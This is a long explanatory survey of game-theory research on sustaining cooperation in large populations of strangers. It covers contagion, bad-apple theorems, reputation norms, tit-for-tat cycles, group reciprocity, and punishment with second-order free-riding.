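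The lower limit on δ is harder to avoid because it approaches 1, though slowly, as the population grows. For any given δ, contagion therefore fails in a large enough population. In an infinite population, it fails however patient the players are. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, points out that a player in such a population has no chance of meeting her partner again, or anyone her partner has met or will ever meet, so the defection she starts never spreads back to her.

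Contagion works better if players meet in larger groups. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, keep the population at twelve and vary how many people play together in each round. They scale payoffs so that each player gets 1 if everyone cooperates and a lone cooperator gets 0. With δ = 0.9, players have no reason to start a contagion if the gain from defecting is at most about 0.70 in pairs, 0.85 in groups of six, and 0.90 when all twelve play together. A defector in a group of six turns five people into defectors at once, so the punishment reaches her sooner.

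Duffy and Xie tested this in a laboratory. As people gained experience, those in groups of six cooperated significantly more than those in pairs. The population was the same size in both cases, so this is evidence about how fast news of a defection spreads. It is weak evidence about whether a thousand strangers would cooperate as well as twelve. Duffy and Xie also mention an earlier experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, in which a norm of cooperation emerged when people kept the same partner but not when pairs were matched at random.

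### Bad apples

A more serious problem is that contagion works only if everyone is willing to cooperate. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Ellison's remark that contagion would not support cooperation if a single "crazy" player always defected. Such a player would start a contagion in the first round and another each time the players returned to cooperating. In a population of a million, nearly everyone would be defecting by round 23, and players who expected this would have little reason to cooperate in the meantime.

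Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous game with a few players who defect in every round, whatever happens. In their model, each player may turn out to be such a "bad apple". A game is anonymous if a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others choose each action. The public goods game is anonymous in this sense, and so is a prisoner's dilemma between partners who can't recognise each other.

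Suppose people expect about 100 bad apples but don't know the exact number. If a rational player starts behaving like a bad apple, the population acts as if it had one more. Since 101 bad apples are almost as likely as 100, her switch barely changes the chances of anything that happens next. Rational players would therefore copy the bad apples if bad apples earned much more than they did. In any round of the public goods game, everyone receives the same share of the pot, so a player who keeps her unit gets one unit more than a player who contributes. The bad apples' advantage therefore stays small only if rational players hardly ever contribute.

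With r = 2 and a large population, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula implies that the average share of rounds in which rational players contribute is at most four times the probability of the most likely number of bad apples. If each player is independently a bad apple with the same small probability, the limits are as follows.

| Expected number of bad apples | Most that rational players can contribute |
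|---|---|
| 1 | no limit |
| 3 | 90% of rounds |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |

The damage depends on the number of bad apples, not their share of the population. A hundred do as much damage among 100 million players as among 10,000.

These limits hold however patient the players are, even if everyone can see exactly what everyone else did. They are stricter than the limits on repeated play in the previous section, which sufficiently patient players could escape. Even random auditing fails here, because its punishment relies on offenders continuing to contribute, and neither bad apples nor players imitating them do.

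The theorem depends on people being unsure how many bad apples there are. If everyone knew there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would reveal that a rational player had cheated. A large population of strangers probably couldn't know the exact number.

### Holding defectors below the average

When players can recognise one another, they can cooperate with most people and defect on known defectors. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show that this can sustain cooperation if the other players can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. They call an action "population dominant" if anyone who takes it always does better than the average player, by a margin proportional to the share of players who act differently. If bad apples have such an action, cooperation collapses in large populations, as before, because a punishment that hurts the average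 player as much as the defector gives nobody a reason to behave better than a defector.

In a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched players who know each other's names, defection is not population dominant. Rational players can cooperate with each other and defect against the bad apples, who then earn less than everyone else. If everyone observes all past play and players are patient enough, all rational players can cooperate in every round, and they don't need more patience in a larger population.

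A public good is different because nobody can exclude a bad apple from it. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, contributions collapse even when players can reward contributors with money. A bad apple contributes nothing and pays nobody but still enjoys the public good in full, while the payments only move money among the other players and lose a cent in the dollar. Fines can work if players can impose them on people who don't want to pay, whereas a bad apple can always refuse to give rewards.

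Many activities lie between these two cases. Suppose helping a partner lowers the helper's payoff by C, raises the partner's by B and raises everybody else's by X. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in the preprint *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, calculate that cooperation collapses in a large population if X is more than (B − C)/2. If C is 1 and B is 3, the threshold is 1. When X is above the threshold, a defector whom nobody helps still gains more from other people's helping than the average player does, after subtracting the helpers' losses. When X is below it, refusing to help her is enough of a punishment.

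The preprint also considers a population of workers and a separate population of paymasters, who can reward the workers for effort. If each paymaster might be someone who never pays, then in large populations almost nobody pays and almost nobody works. A single paymaster with enough money can get every rational worker to work. The same is true of a group of paymasters if everyone knows that none of them is the kind who never pays.

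### Reputation and justified refusals

Players who defect only against defectors need a way to identify them, which in a large population means keeping records. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) also includes a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that the community updates systematically. Biologists and economists call cooperation based on such labels indirect reciprocity, because people who help are later helped by someone other than the person they helped.

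The simplest label is a score that goes up when a person helps and down when she refuses, which researchers call image scoring. This method is flawed because it penalises justified refusals. Suppose Alice meets Bob, who never helps anyone. Refusing to help Bob keeps free-riders from prospering, but it lowers Alice's score, and strangers may then refuse to help her. If Alice cares about her score, she should help Bob, and if everyone reasons this way, Bob prospers without helping anyone.

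A better norm also considers whom she refused. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "leading eight", norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s. Under these norms, everyone has either a good or a bad reputation, and an observer judges each act by the reputations of both people involved. There are eight situations to judge, because the person acting and the recipient may each be good or bad, and the person acting may help or refuse. The leading eight agree on five of them. Helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the reputation of the person acting, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. Each of the other three can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

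These norms solve Alice's problem, because she can refuse Bob and stay good. They also let people recover from mistakes. Someone who refuses a good person by accident becomes bad, but can become good again by helping the next good person she meets. Under contagion, by contrast, a single mistaken refusal can lead everyone to stop helping.

Another solution is to change what people see. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models an infinite population in which players meet in pairs, see a few of each other's past actions, and know that a small fraction of the population is committed to fixed strategies. If players see only what their partner did, the outcome depends on the payoffs. When defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, always defecting is the only stable outcome. When defecting gains more against a defector, cooperation can survive if players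 see at least two past actions. In this cooperative outcome, everyone cooperates with a partner who has no visible defections and defects on one with two or more, while some players also defect on a partner with just one.

Heller and Mohlin find that a record supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma if it shows what a person did when her partner cooperated and leaves out what she did when her partner defected. If Alice and Bob both defect, for example, Alice's defection doesn't appear on her record. Cooperation between pairs can therefore survive in a population of any size, even with some committed defectors.

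### Reputation in groups

A public good involves more than two people, and a contributor can't help the good members of her group without also helping the bad ones. Wei and colleagues ask which norms work in that case. In their model, random groups from an infinite population play the public goods game. Everyone can see whether each player's reputation is good or bad, and an observer updates it after the game according to a norm the whole population shares.

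For groups of three, they checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy for responding to reputations. They set three error rates at 2% each: the chance that a player who means to contribute fails to, the chance that an observer wrongly calls someone good, and the chance that an observer wrongly calls someone bad. They looked for cooperative combinations whose strategy is evolutionarily stable as long as the norm stays the same.

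| Multiplier r | Stable cooperative pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 pairs that survive at r = 1.1 follow a rule that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes if everyone else in her group is good. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good player withholds her contribution, and observers still consider her good. At r = 2, populations that follow this rule achieve more than 91% of the possible gains from cooperation.

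Players need to withhold even when only one other member is bad, because a free-rider who enters a cooperative population will nearly always be the only bad member of her group. If the other two keep contributing, she benefits from both contributions and keeps her own unit. Groups with two bad members are so rare that the norm's treatment of them hardly matters. With three players, a norm covers twelve situations, and the rule settles five of them, as the leading eight do. The other seven can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms.

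The rule is necessary for cooperation only when contributing produces little more than the contributor gives up, or when we require cooperation to be both very high and robust. At r = 2, another 528 cooperative pairs are stable without it, so Wei and colleagues' claim that the rule is necessary and sufficient for cooperation is too strong.

How small r can be depends on the error rates. To first order, a population using one of the 128 pairs can keep out players who always defect if

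r > 1 + ⅔g + γ(e + b),

where g is the rate of wrongly good judgements, b the rate of wrongly bad ones, and e the rate of failed contributions. The value of γ is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the pair. With all three error rates at 2%, the threshold is between 1.013 and 1.093. Even a barely productive public good is then enough.

But these are groups of three, and the rule becomes much more demanding as groups grow. Suppose 98% of the population is in good standing.

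| Group size | Chance that all the other members are good |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 13.5% |

In groups of 100, good players would withhold most of the time, although almost everyone is good. To match the 96% that groups of three achieve, 99.96% of the population would have to be in good standing, and errors alone could prevent that. In groups of three, the population loses about 3e + 2b of its gains to errors, because any of the three may fail to contribute and observers may have misjudged either of a player's two companions. By the same reasoning, the loss in groups of 100 is about 100e + 99b, so the population would lose a tenth of its gains if errors occurred only about 0.05% of the time.

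A more lenient rule would sustain cooperation in more large groups, but a lone free-rider could then benefit from nearly all the contributions. Wei and colleagues study mainly groups of three and four. In groups of four, they found 2,048 pairs that follow the same rule, and these again had the highest levels of cooperation. Their framework applies to groups of any size, but they didn't search larger ones, so the figures for groups of 100 are an extrapolation.

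Small groups also explain how the rule can work despite Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem that contributions to a public good collapse. In a group of three, one bad member causes the other two to stop contributing while the rest of the population carries on, so she earns less than the average player. If the whole population shares one public good, withholding contributions because of her hurts everyone equally.

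Twelve of the 128 pairs also have a tipping point. Depending on how many people are good at the start, the population settles into a lasting state in which either most people are good and contribute, or almost everyone is bad and nobody contributes. These norms make it hard for a bad player to recover unless the other members of her group are good. When good players are scarce, she rarely meets two of them at once, so she stays bad, and good players become scarcer still. Pairwise games have no tipping point, because reputations in them always recover to the same level.

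Wei and colleagues found the trap when observers wrongly condemned people 5% of the time and wrongly approved of them only 0.01% of the time. In the case they tested, the trap did not appear when wrongful condemnations were at most about 20 times as common as wrongful approvals. An occasional undeserved good reputation helps a population escape because it gives players with bad reputations someone with a good one to cooperate with.

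The researchers also asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge players' actions in groups of three. Both mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does. When given some background on how successful norms work, they approved more often of withholding from bad players, but they still seldom approved when the group had only one bad player.

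### Records that players can edit

Reputation systems often let people influence their own records. Pei mentions restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews, and cites a finding that only 0.07% of reviews on eBay are negative, although a survey found far more dissatisfied buyers. He models players who can erase any review they have just received but can't invent good ones. A player's partners see how many reviews of each kind she has kept, but not when she received them or how often she has played.

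Pei proves that when players can erase bad reviews, very long-lived players almost never cooperate, even though they can earn good reviews only by cooperating. A player who defects can erase the bad review and keep the record she had, so defecting never worsens her prospects. She will cooperate only if each good review improves them. Her prospects can improve only so far, so once she has an excellent record, she has no reason to cooperate.

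His proof shows that there is a limit to how many rounds a player can cooperate in over her life. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, and players who value the next round at 99% of the current one if they are sure to be alive for it, the limit is about 400 rounds. A player who expects to live for 10,000 rounds therefore cooperates at most about 4% of the time, and one who expects to live for 100,000 rounds at most 0.4%. Here a longer life mainly adds rounds in which she has nothing left to earn, whereas it normally makes a player care more about the future and so easier to motivate.

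Players with shorter lives can do better. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect on everyone. It works only if a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. Lifespans must also be long enough that newcomers care about becoming established, but short enough that established players don't fill the population. Still, cooperation can't come close to 100%, because the equilibrium depends on letting established players defect.

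The remedy is to make missing reviews visible. If a record shows the date of each review, or counts the transactions that produced none, a seller who erases bad reviews will leave suspicious gaps. Pei suggests that platforms could show only the average rating from the last six months, so that a seller has to keep getting good reviews to maintain an excellent record. Showing the last 50 reviews, however old, wouldn't help, since she could collect 50 good ones and then erase everything that followed.

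## Whether any cooperative strategy survives invasion by others

The reputation norms that Wei and colleagues studied can keep free-riders out as long as everyone keeps judging by the same norm. A fully evolutionarily stable strategy must drive out every rare alternative, not just free-riders. Most research on whether cooperative strategies can do this concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round.

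### Tit-for-tat

The best-known candidate is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) recounts how it became famous by winning a tournament. The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists for programs that could play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then matched them all against one another in games of 200 rounds.

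A defector can exploit tit-for-tat only in the first round. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with r = 1.5, a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player does worse than a cooperator would if δ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for "never again". Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded that tit-for-tat was evolutionarily stable.

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable, and neither is any other pure strategy (one that never chooses at random). This is because payoffs depend only on what players actually do. In a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so nobody ever has to retaliate. A player who would never retaliate therefore earns exactly as much as everyone else, and tit-for-tat can't drive her out. Other pure strategies have the same weakness,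 because two players who both follow one never encounter some situations, and a variant that differs only in those situations earns the same payoff as the original.

### How cooperation collapses and returns

If players tend to copy those who earn more, a variant that earns the same as the existing strategy can become more or less common by chance. Suppose unconditional cooperators become more common this way in a population of tit-for-tat players. A defector who then appears can exploit them in every round. With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, she earns more than the cooperators around her once about 63% of the population cooperates unconditionally. Greater patience barely raises this threshold, which never exceeds two-thirds. Above it, defectors can spread, although they could never have invaded a population that used only tit-for-tat. Game theorists call this an indirect invasion, because the spread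 of a strategy that earns the same as the existing one allows another strategy to earn more.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that such a route leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated game if another round is likely enough. That includes universal defection. A population of defectors can't drive out "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies the other player from then on, because among defectors it always defects. Now suppose someone arrives who cooperates twice before she starts copying. A suspicious partner responds to her first cooperation by cooperating, and the two of them cooperate from then on. (An ordinary tit-for-tat player would fall out of step with a suspicious one, and they would take turns to defect.)

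With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the newcomer earns more than the defectors once about 10% of the population is suspicious. With δ = 0.99, 1% is enough. In this example, a population can move from defection to cooperation far more easily than the reverse, though the figures would differ for other newcomers.

The theorem therefore predicts that cooperation and defection will keep replacing each other, and it gives no reason to expect defection to win in the end. García and van Veelen's simulations show the same pattern. The simulations started with populations of defectors and let strategies mutate with no limit on their complexity. Cooperation rose, collapsed and rose again. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the transitions between equilibria in populations of more than 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Axelrod had already seen cycles in 1987, in simulations with only 20 players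 and at most 150 generations.

More intelligent strategies wouldn't end the cycles. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer could carry out. How much a population cooperates depends more on which new strategies its members try, and how often.

### How much a tie matters

Defenders of tit-for-tat can reply that evolutionary stability is too strict a test. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, which no rare alternative can beat. Tit-for-tat is one of them when players are patient enough. A population that uses it can stop cooperating only after a run of chance changes, which may take a long time.

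André, in *Evolutionary parsimony*, goes further and doubts that exact ties in payoff matter in biology at all. He regards them as a degenerate case unlikely to occur in living things, and thinks stronger evolutionary pressures usually outweigh indirect invasion. If every difference between any two strategies affects payoffs even slightly, no two strategies are strictly neutral relative to each other.

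However, tit-for-tat players have to keep track of what their partners did, while unconditional cooperators don't. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) considers the possibility that such complexity lowers a strategy's payoff. If it does, even slightly, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than tit-for-tat players as long as there are no defectors. They would then spread by selection, which is faster than chance.

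Mistakes can also break ties between strategies in cooperation's favour. If players sometimes defect by accident, others may retaliate, and a player who never retaliates no longer earns the same as one who does. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. It must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only mistakes could produce. A modified version of tit-for-tat meets this condition.

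An evolutionarily stable cooperative strategy exists in two-player games where players sometimes make mistakes, so García and van Veelen's claim that cooperation must collapse is too strong for these games. But Boyd found that unconditional defection is evolutionarily stable too, and we can't tell from this which of the two a population will reach or how long it will stay there.

### Time spent cooperating

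If populations move back and forth between cooperation and defection, the share of time they spend cooperating is a more useful measure. Many earlier simulations had found high levels of cooperation only when helpers gave up little compared with the benefit they provided. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (August 2026), reports much better results for large populations. It simulates pairs of players who meet for endless rounds. A player who remembers one round has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone, and a player who remembers two rounds has sixteen.

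In each generation, everyone plays at least one repeated game with a random partner. A few players then switch to a new strategy at random, which Nowak calls mutation. Each of the others compares her payoff with that of one randomly chosen player, and the higher that player's payoff, the more likely she is to copy that player's strategy.

In populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. In populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, players who remembered one round reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma. They often failed to reach it in games like Chicken where the best outcome is to take turns, but players who remembered two rounds came close to the maximum in all 289 games for which Nowak averaged results over repeated runs.

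Cooperation is hardest to sustain when helpers give up almost as much as their partners gain. When a helper gave up 0.95 to give the partner 1 (equivalent to a two-player public goods game with r of about 1.03), players who remembered two rounds cooperated about 54% of the time in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. When the helper gave up 0.99, players who remembered one round cooperated only in populations of at least about 2,500, and their cooperation rate reached 91% in populations of 100,000. Cooperation collapsed when the helper gave up between 0.997 and 0.998, which left almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

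*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) had already found that mutation can increase cooperation, but it simulated populations of only 100 or 200, in which cooperation hardly evolved when its cost was high. The mutation rate matters a great deal even in larger populations. With a cost of 0.95, fairly strong selection and players who remembered one round, Nowak's populations of 1,000 behaved as follows:

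| Mutation rate per generation | State of the population |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Defecting for more of the time than cooperating |
| 0.03% to 4% | Cooperating more than 90% of the time |
| Above 5% | Nearly always somewhere in between |

Mutation shortens periods of defection because it introduces the tit-for-tat-like strategies that can invade defectors. With somewhat weaker selection, these periods lasted around 100,000 generations when mutations were rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.5%.

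The effect of mutation on cooperation depends on population size. Cooperation usually ends when players drift towards being too lenient. In a population of 1,000, mutation steadily adds new strategies, which keeps the population diverse and slows this drift. At a mutation rate of 0.03%, periods of cooperation lasted about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. In a population of 100, mutation only shortened these periods.

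These results depend on several conditions. Nowak's players err as rarely as once in 10,000 moves, and when they err about 1% of the time, some games no longer reach the maximum payoff. New strategies tend to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, and when Nowak drew the probabilities evenly instead, many games stayed below the maximum. Players also have to be somewhat haphazard in whom they copy, because those who nearly always copy whoever earned more get stuck in defection. But the results hardly change if games end after an average of 1,000 rounds, or if players judge a strategy by the outcome of a single game.

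### From pairs to groups

Nowak's results favour large populations, but his players still interact in pairs. In a larger group, such as the owners of Hume's meadow, retaliating against a free-rider also hurts the contributors.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson studied this problem in 1988. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) restates their model. In it, groups of n players form at random from a large population and play the public goods game repeatedly. Players learn how many people contributed but not who they were. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and then contribute only if at least k of the other n − 1 players did so in the previous round.

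If k is less than n − 1, reciprocators tolerate at least one free-rider. A lone defector in their group can then benefit from everyone else's contributions indefinitely, so defectors invade. Reciprocators keep defectors out only under the strictest rule, k = n − 1, where they tolerate no free-riders. This rule requires the same δ as "never again", except that δ here is the chance of another round.

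Even the strictest rule is only neutrally stable, because more tolerant players can spread by drift and allow defectors to invade, as unconditional cooperators do in the two-player game.

Larger groups also make it harder for cooperation to get started. A strict reciprocator benefits from reciprocity only if all the other members of her group are reciprocators too, and otherwise she wastes her first contribution. If a share p of the population are strict reciprocators and the rest always defect, the chance of such a group is pⁿ⁻¹. Strict reciprocators therefore do better than defectors when

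pⁿ⁻¹ × (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − r/n.

The table gives the value of p at which this happens when r = 2 and δ = 0.99. The last column shows how long cooperation lasts on average if everyone in the group is a strict reciprocator but each member fails to contribute 1% of the time.

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed | Average rounds of cooperation with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 20 |
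| 10 | 59% | 10 |
| 100 | 95% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.0 |

In groups of a thousand, then, strict reciprocators lose ground to defectors if even 1% of the population defects.

Choi and Huhh show that mistakes help in one way in this model, by breaking the tie between strict and tolerant players. When somebody accidentally fails to contribute, strict players stop contributing at once, while a tolerant player contributes for another round and does worse as a result. The strict rule is then evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare enough and the game is likely enough to continue. How rare mistakes must be depends on group size. With r = 2 and a 1% error rate, the strict rule can't keep defectors out of groups of more than about 70, however likely another round is, because mistakes end cooperation so soon that defectors lose too little by ending it themselves.

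More tolerant rules can also become stable, for a different reason. A group that tolerates one failure survives an occasional mistake, but a defector uses up that allowance, so the next mistake by anyone else ends cooperation for her too. Even if a large group tolerates as many failures as it expects, the patience required still grows exponentially with the number of players. Such a rule punishes everyone whenever contributions fall below a threshold, so Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on collective punishment applies.

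### Generous strategies in larger groups

These rules depend on a sharp cut-off, but a player could respond more gradually. For example, she could contribute with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the last round. This group version of tit-for-tat belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studies how this family performs as groups grow.

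A player who uses a zero-determinant strategy forces a linear relationship between her own long-run payoff and the average payoff of the others, whatever they do. The strategies useful for cooperation are the "generous" ones. If a generous player's payoff falls one unit short of the payoff from full cooperation, the others' average falls s units short, where s is between 0 and 1. The others lose almost as much as she does when s is close to 1, while a lower s makes her more forgiving and leaves her with a larger share of the loss.

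Suppose one defector joins n − 1 generous players who all have the same s. Let G be each generous player's shortfall and D the defector's. From the point of view of any generous player, the others are n − 2 generous players and the defector, so their average shortfall satisfies

((n − 2)G + D)/(n − 1) = sG,

which rearranges to

D = G × (s(n − 1) − (n − 2)).

The defector does worse than she would under full cooperation only if D is positive, which requires s > 1 − 1/(n − 1). This means s must be above 0.67 in a group of four, 0.86 in a group of eight, and 0.999 in a group of a thousand. Most of the others in a large group are cooperators, so a player who reacts to the group's average barely punishes the defector unless that player forgives almost nothing. A player with s = 1 forgives nothing, which makes her vulnerable to accidental defections.

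Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players with r = 2. Players chose among five strategies: always defecting, always contributing, the group version of tit-for-tat, a generous strategy with s = 0.8, and an extortionate strategy that guarantees its user at least the average payoff. In groups of four, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. Extortion and tit-for-tat both tie with unconditional defection, so they can spread by chance among defectors and make it possible for the generous strategy to spread. In groups of eight, the generous strategy was no longer stable, and the population settled on defection or extortion.

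Hilbe and colleagues also let players use any strategy based only on the previous round, with r = 2.4, in case there was a better strategy than the original five. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups but still fell as groups grew. One of the more successful strategies was win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player contributes only after a round where everyone did the same thing. Populations were close to this strategy more than 20% of the time in groups of fewer than five, and 12% of the time in groups of seven.

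### When the benefits grow with the group

All these simulations of group play hold r fixed as the group grows. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) instead holds r/n at 0.85. It simulates groups of two to ten, whose players play an average of 25 rounds together and make mistakes 5% of the time. Under these conditions, win-stay, lose-shift, which the paper calls "all-or-none", is the most successful strategy at every group size.

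All-or-none succeeds because it recovers from mistakes. After one player accidentally defects, everybody defects in the next round, and because that round is unanimous, everybody then contributes again. Unconditional cooperators can't drift in as they do with tit-for-tat, because all-or-none players exploit them when mistakes occur.

But unanimity is hard to maintain in a large group. If all players use this strategy, the share of rounds in which they intend to contribute is almost exactly the chance that nobody makes a mistake in a round. With 5% errors, this is 90% in pairs, 60% in groups of ten and 0.6% in groups of 100. Pinheiro and colleagues found that players evolve to accept slightly less than unanimity when mistakes are more common, which helps. Even so, results for groups of ten with an r of 8.5 are weak evidence about groups of a thousand, where r would have to be 850 to keep the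 same ratio to group size.

### Longer memories

Perhaps larger groups could cooperate if their members remembered more. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) separately varies the number of players in a game, the number in the population, and the number of past rounds that players remember. Other models often conflate these. The players count how often they and the others contributed over the remembered rounds.

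Stewart and Plotkin call a cooperative strategy "robust" if, once everyone uses it, selection doesn't favour any rare strategy that would fail to sustain full cooperation. Robust strategies can still give way by drift to similar ones that are less robust, so cooperation and defection keep replacing each other. Stewart and Plotkin therefore compare how likely randomly chosen cooperative and defecting strategies are to be robust, which determines how much of the time a population cooperates.

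As groups grow, robust cooperative strategies become rarer and robust defecting ones more common. A larger population has the opposite effect. For a group of any size, some robust cooperative strategies exist if the population is large enough. This agrees with Nowak's finding that large populations help cooperation.

Cooperation is hardest to sustain when the whole population plays as a single group. Only strategies like tit-for-tat, which forgive nothing, can be robust in that case, and they don't keep cooperation stable when players make mistakes. The formula for generous strategies helps explain why only unforgiving strategies can be robust. If everyone is in the same group, a strategy is robust only if a defector does no better than the people around her. D must then be at least as large as G, which is possible only if s = 1. When there are many groups, it's enough that she does worse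 than cooperators in groups without a defector.

Longer memory makes robust cooperation more common because it adds strategies that can punish someone who defects only occasionally. It helps defection less, since defectors are already defecting and have no further way to punish an occasional cooperator. But remembering more doesn't make any individual strategy safer. If a strategy that remembers only one round resists every other one-round strategy, it also resists strategies with longer memories.

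Longer memory helps cooperation least in large groups. Stewart and Plotkin let memory evolve in a population of ten, with r = 1.2. When players met in pairs, memories lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, over 50,000 generations they evolved to remember only about two rounds, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

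Nobody has run such simulations for groups of a thousand. Hilbe and colleagues explain that the general method for calculating payoffs tracks every combination of players' choices, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional player. This limits the method to groups of about five to ten. Their formula for zero-determinant strategies applies to groups of any size and leads to the same general conclusion as the simulations.

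Hilbe and colleagues conclude that repeated interactions alone can't sustain large-scale cooperation unless larger groups are also more productive. They suggest that people sustain it by rewarding or punishing one another individually, forming alliances or setting up institutions. All of these take effort or resources, so people's willingness to do them also needs explaining.

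## Punishing free-riders, and who pays for the punishment

A group that stops contributing because of one free-rider hurts everybody, whereas a fine hurts only the free-rider. In the public goods game, a player who keeps her unit gains 1 − r/n. A fine therefore deters her if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > 1 − r/n.

With four players and r = 2, the expected fine must be more than half a unit. As the group grows, this threshold rises towards one unit if r stays fixed and doesn't change if r/n stays fixed, so an expected fine of one unit is enough in a group of any size. Such a fine makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, so it works even on players who care nothing about the future and expect nobody else to contribute. However, it is difficult to get anyone to impose the fine.

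### Second-order free-riding

Hume left punishment to magistrates. Without them, the owners of his meadow would have to punish one another, which takes time and effort and makes enemies. Suppose ten players play with r = 2, so that a player gains 0.8 by keeping a unit instead of contributing it. Three of them are punishers, and each will give up 0.1 to take 0.3 from any free-rider. Together they take 0.9 from a free-rider, which is more than she gains and so enough to deter her.

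| Player | Payoff if one player free-rides | Payoff if everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 1.7 | 2 |
| Contributor who doesn't punish | 1.8 | 2 |
| Free-rider | 1.9 | – |

The free-rider gets 1.9, when she would have gotten 2 by contributing. But whenever somebody free-rides anyway, the punishers end up with 0.1 less than the other contributors, who get the same protection without punishing anyone. Contributing to the common good while leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free-riding.

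If the group plays only once, even the three punishers have no reason to punish, since the contributions are already in. If it plays again, getting the free-rider to contribute is worth 0.2 per round to every member, so a punisher may be willing to pay 0.1 if the punishment would fail without her. With exactly three punishers, each is needed, because two can take only 0.6 from the free-rider, which is too little. With four, each can leave the punishing to the other three. In a group of a thousand, one more contributor is worth only 0.002 per round to each member, so even a punisher who is needed would wait fifty rounds to get her 0.1 back.

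The group could punish people who fail to punish, but that takes effort too, so somebody would have to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, complain that social scientists usually escape this regress by assuming that a state does the punishing, that punishers lose nothing by punishing, or that the regress goes on forever. They argue that the first assumption leaves the origin of states unexplained, that the problem returns if punishers lose anything at all, and that an infinite chain of punishers looks like a mathematical trick.

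### When there is little to punish

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that an unpunished free-rider earns a fixed amount more than the contributors in her group, however rare free-riding is, whereas a punisher falls behind other contributors only when there is somebody to punish. The punisher's disadvantage therefore almost disappears once nearly everyone contributes. Groups with many punishers also do better than groups with few, so even a weak tendency for successful groups to replace or influence unsuccessful ones may outweigh this small disadvantage.

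The simulations covered groups ranging from a handful of people to a few hundred. Without punishment, competition between groups sustained cooperation only in small groups. With punishment, it sustained cooperation in much larger groups too. The researchers accept that defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single isolated population, so the argument applies only to populations divided into many groups.

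The size of the punishers' disadvantage also depends on mistakes. Suppose each player accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, and every punisher pays 0.1 units to fine each offender. In a group of ten, each punisher pays about 0.009 units per round. In a group of a thousand, there are about ten offenders per round, so each punisher pays about one unit, which is everything she gains from cooperation when r = 2. If only four punishers fined each offender, the fine would still total 1.2 units, and the whole group would spend only about four units per round. Mistakes could help to stabilise cooperation in repeated games, but here they add to the punishers' costs.

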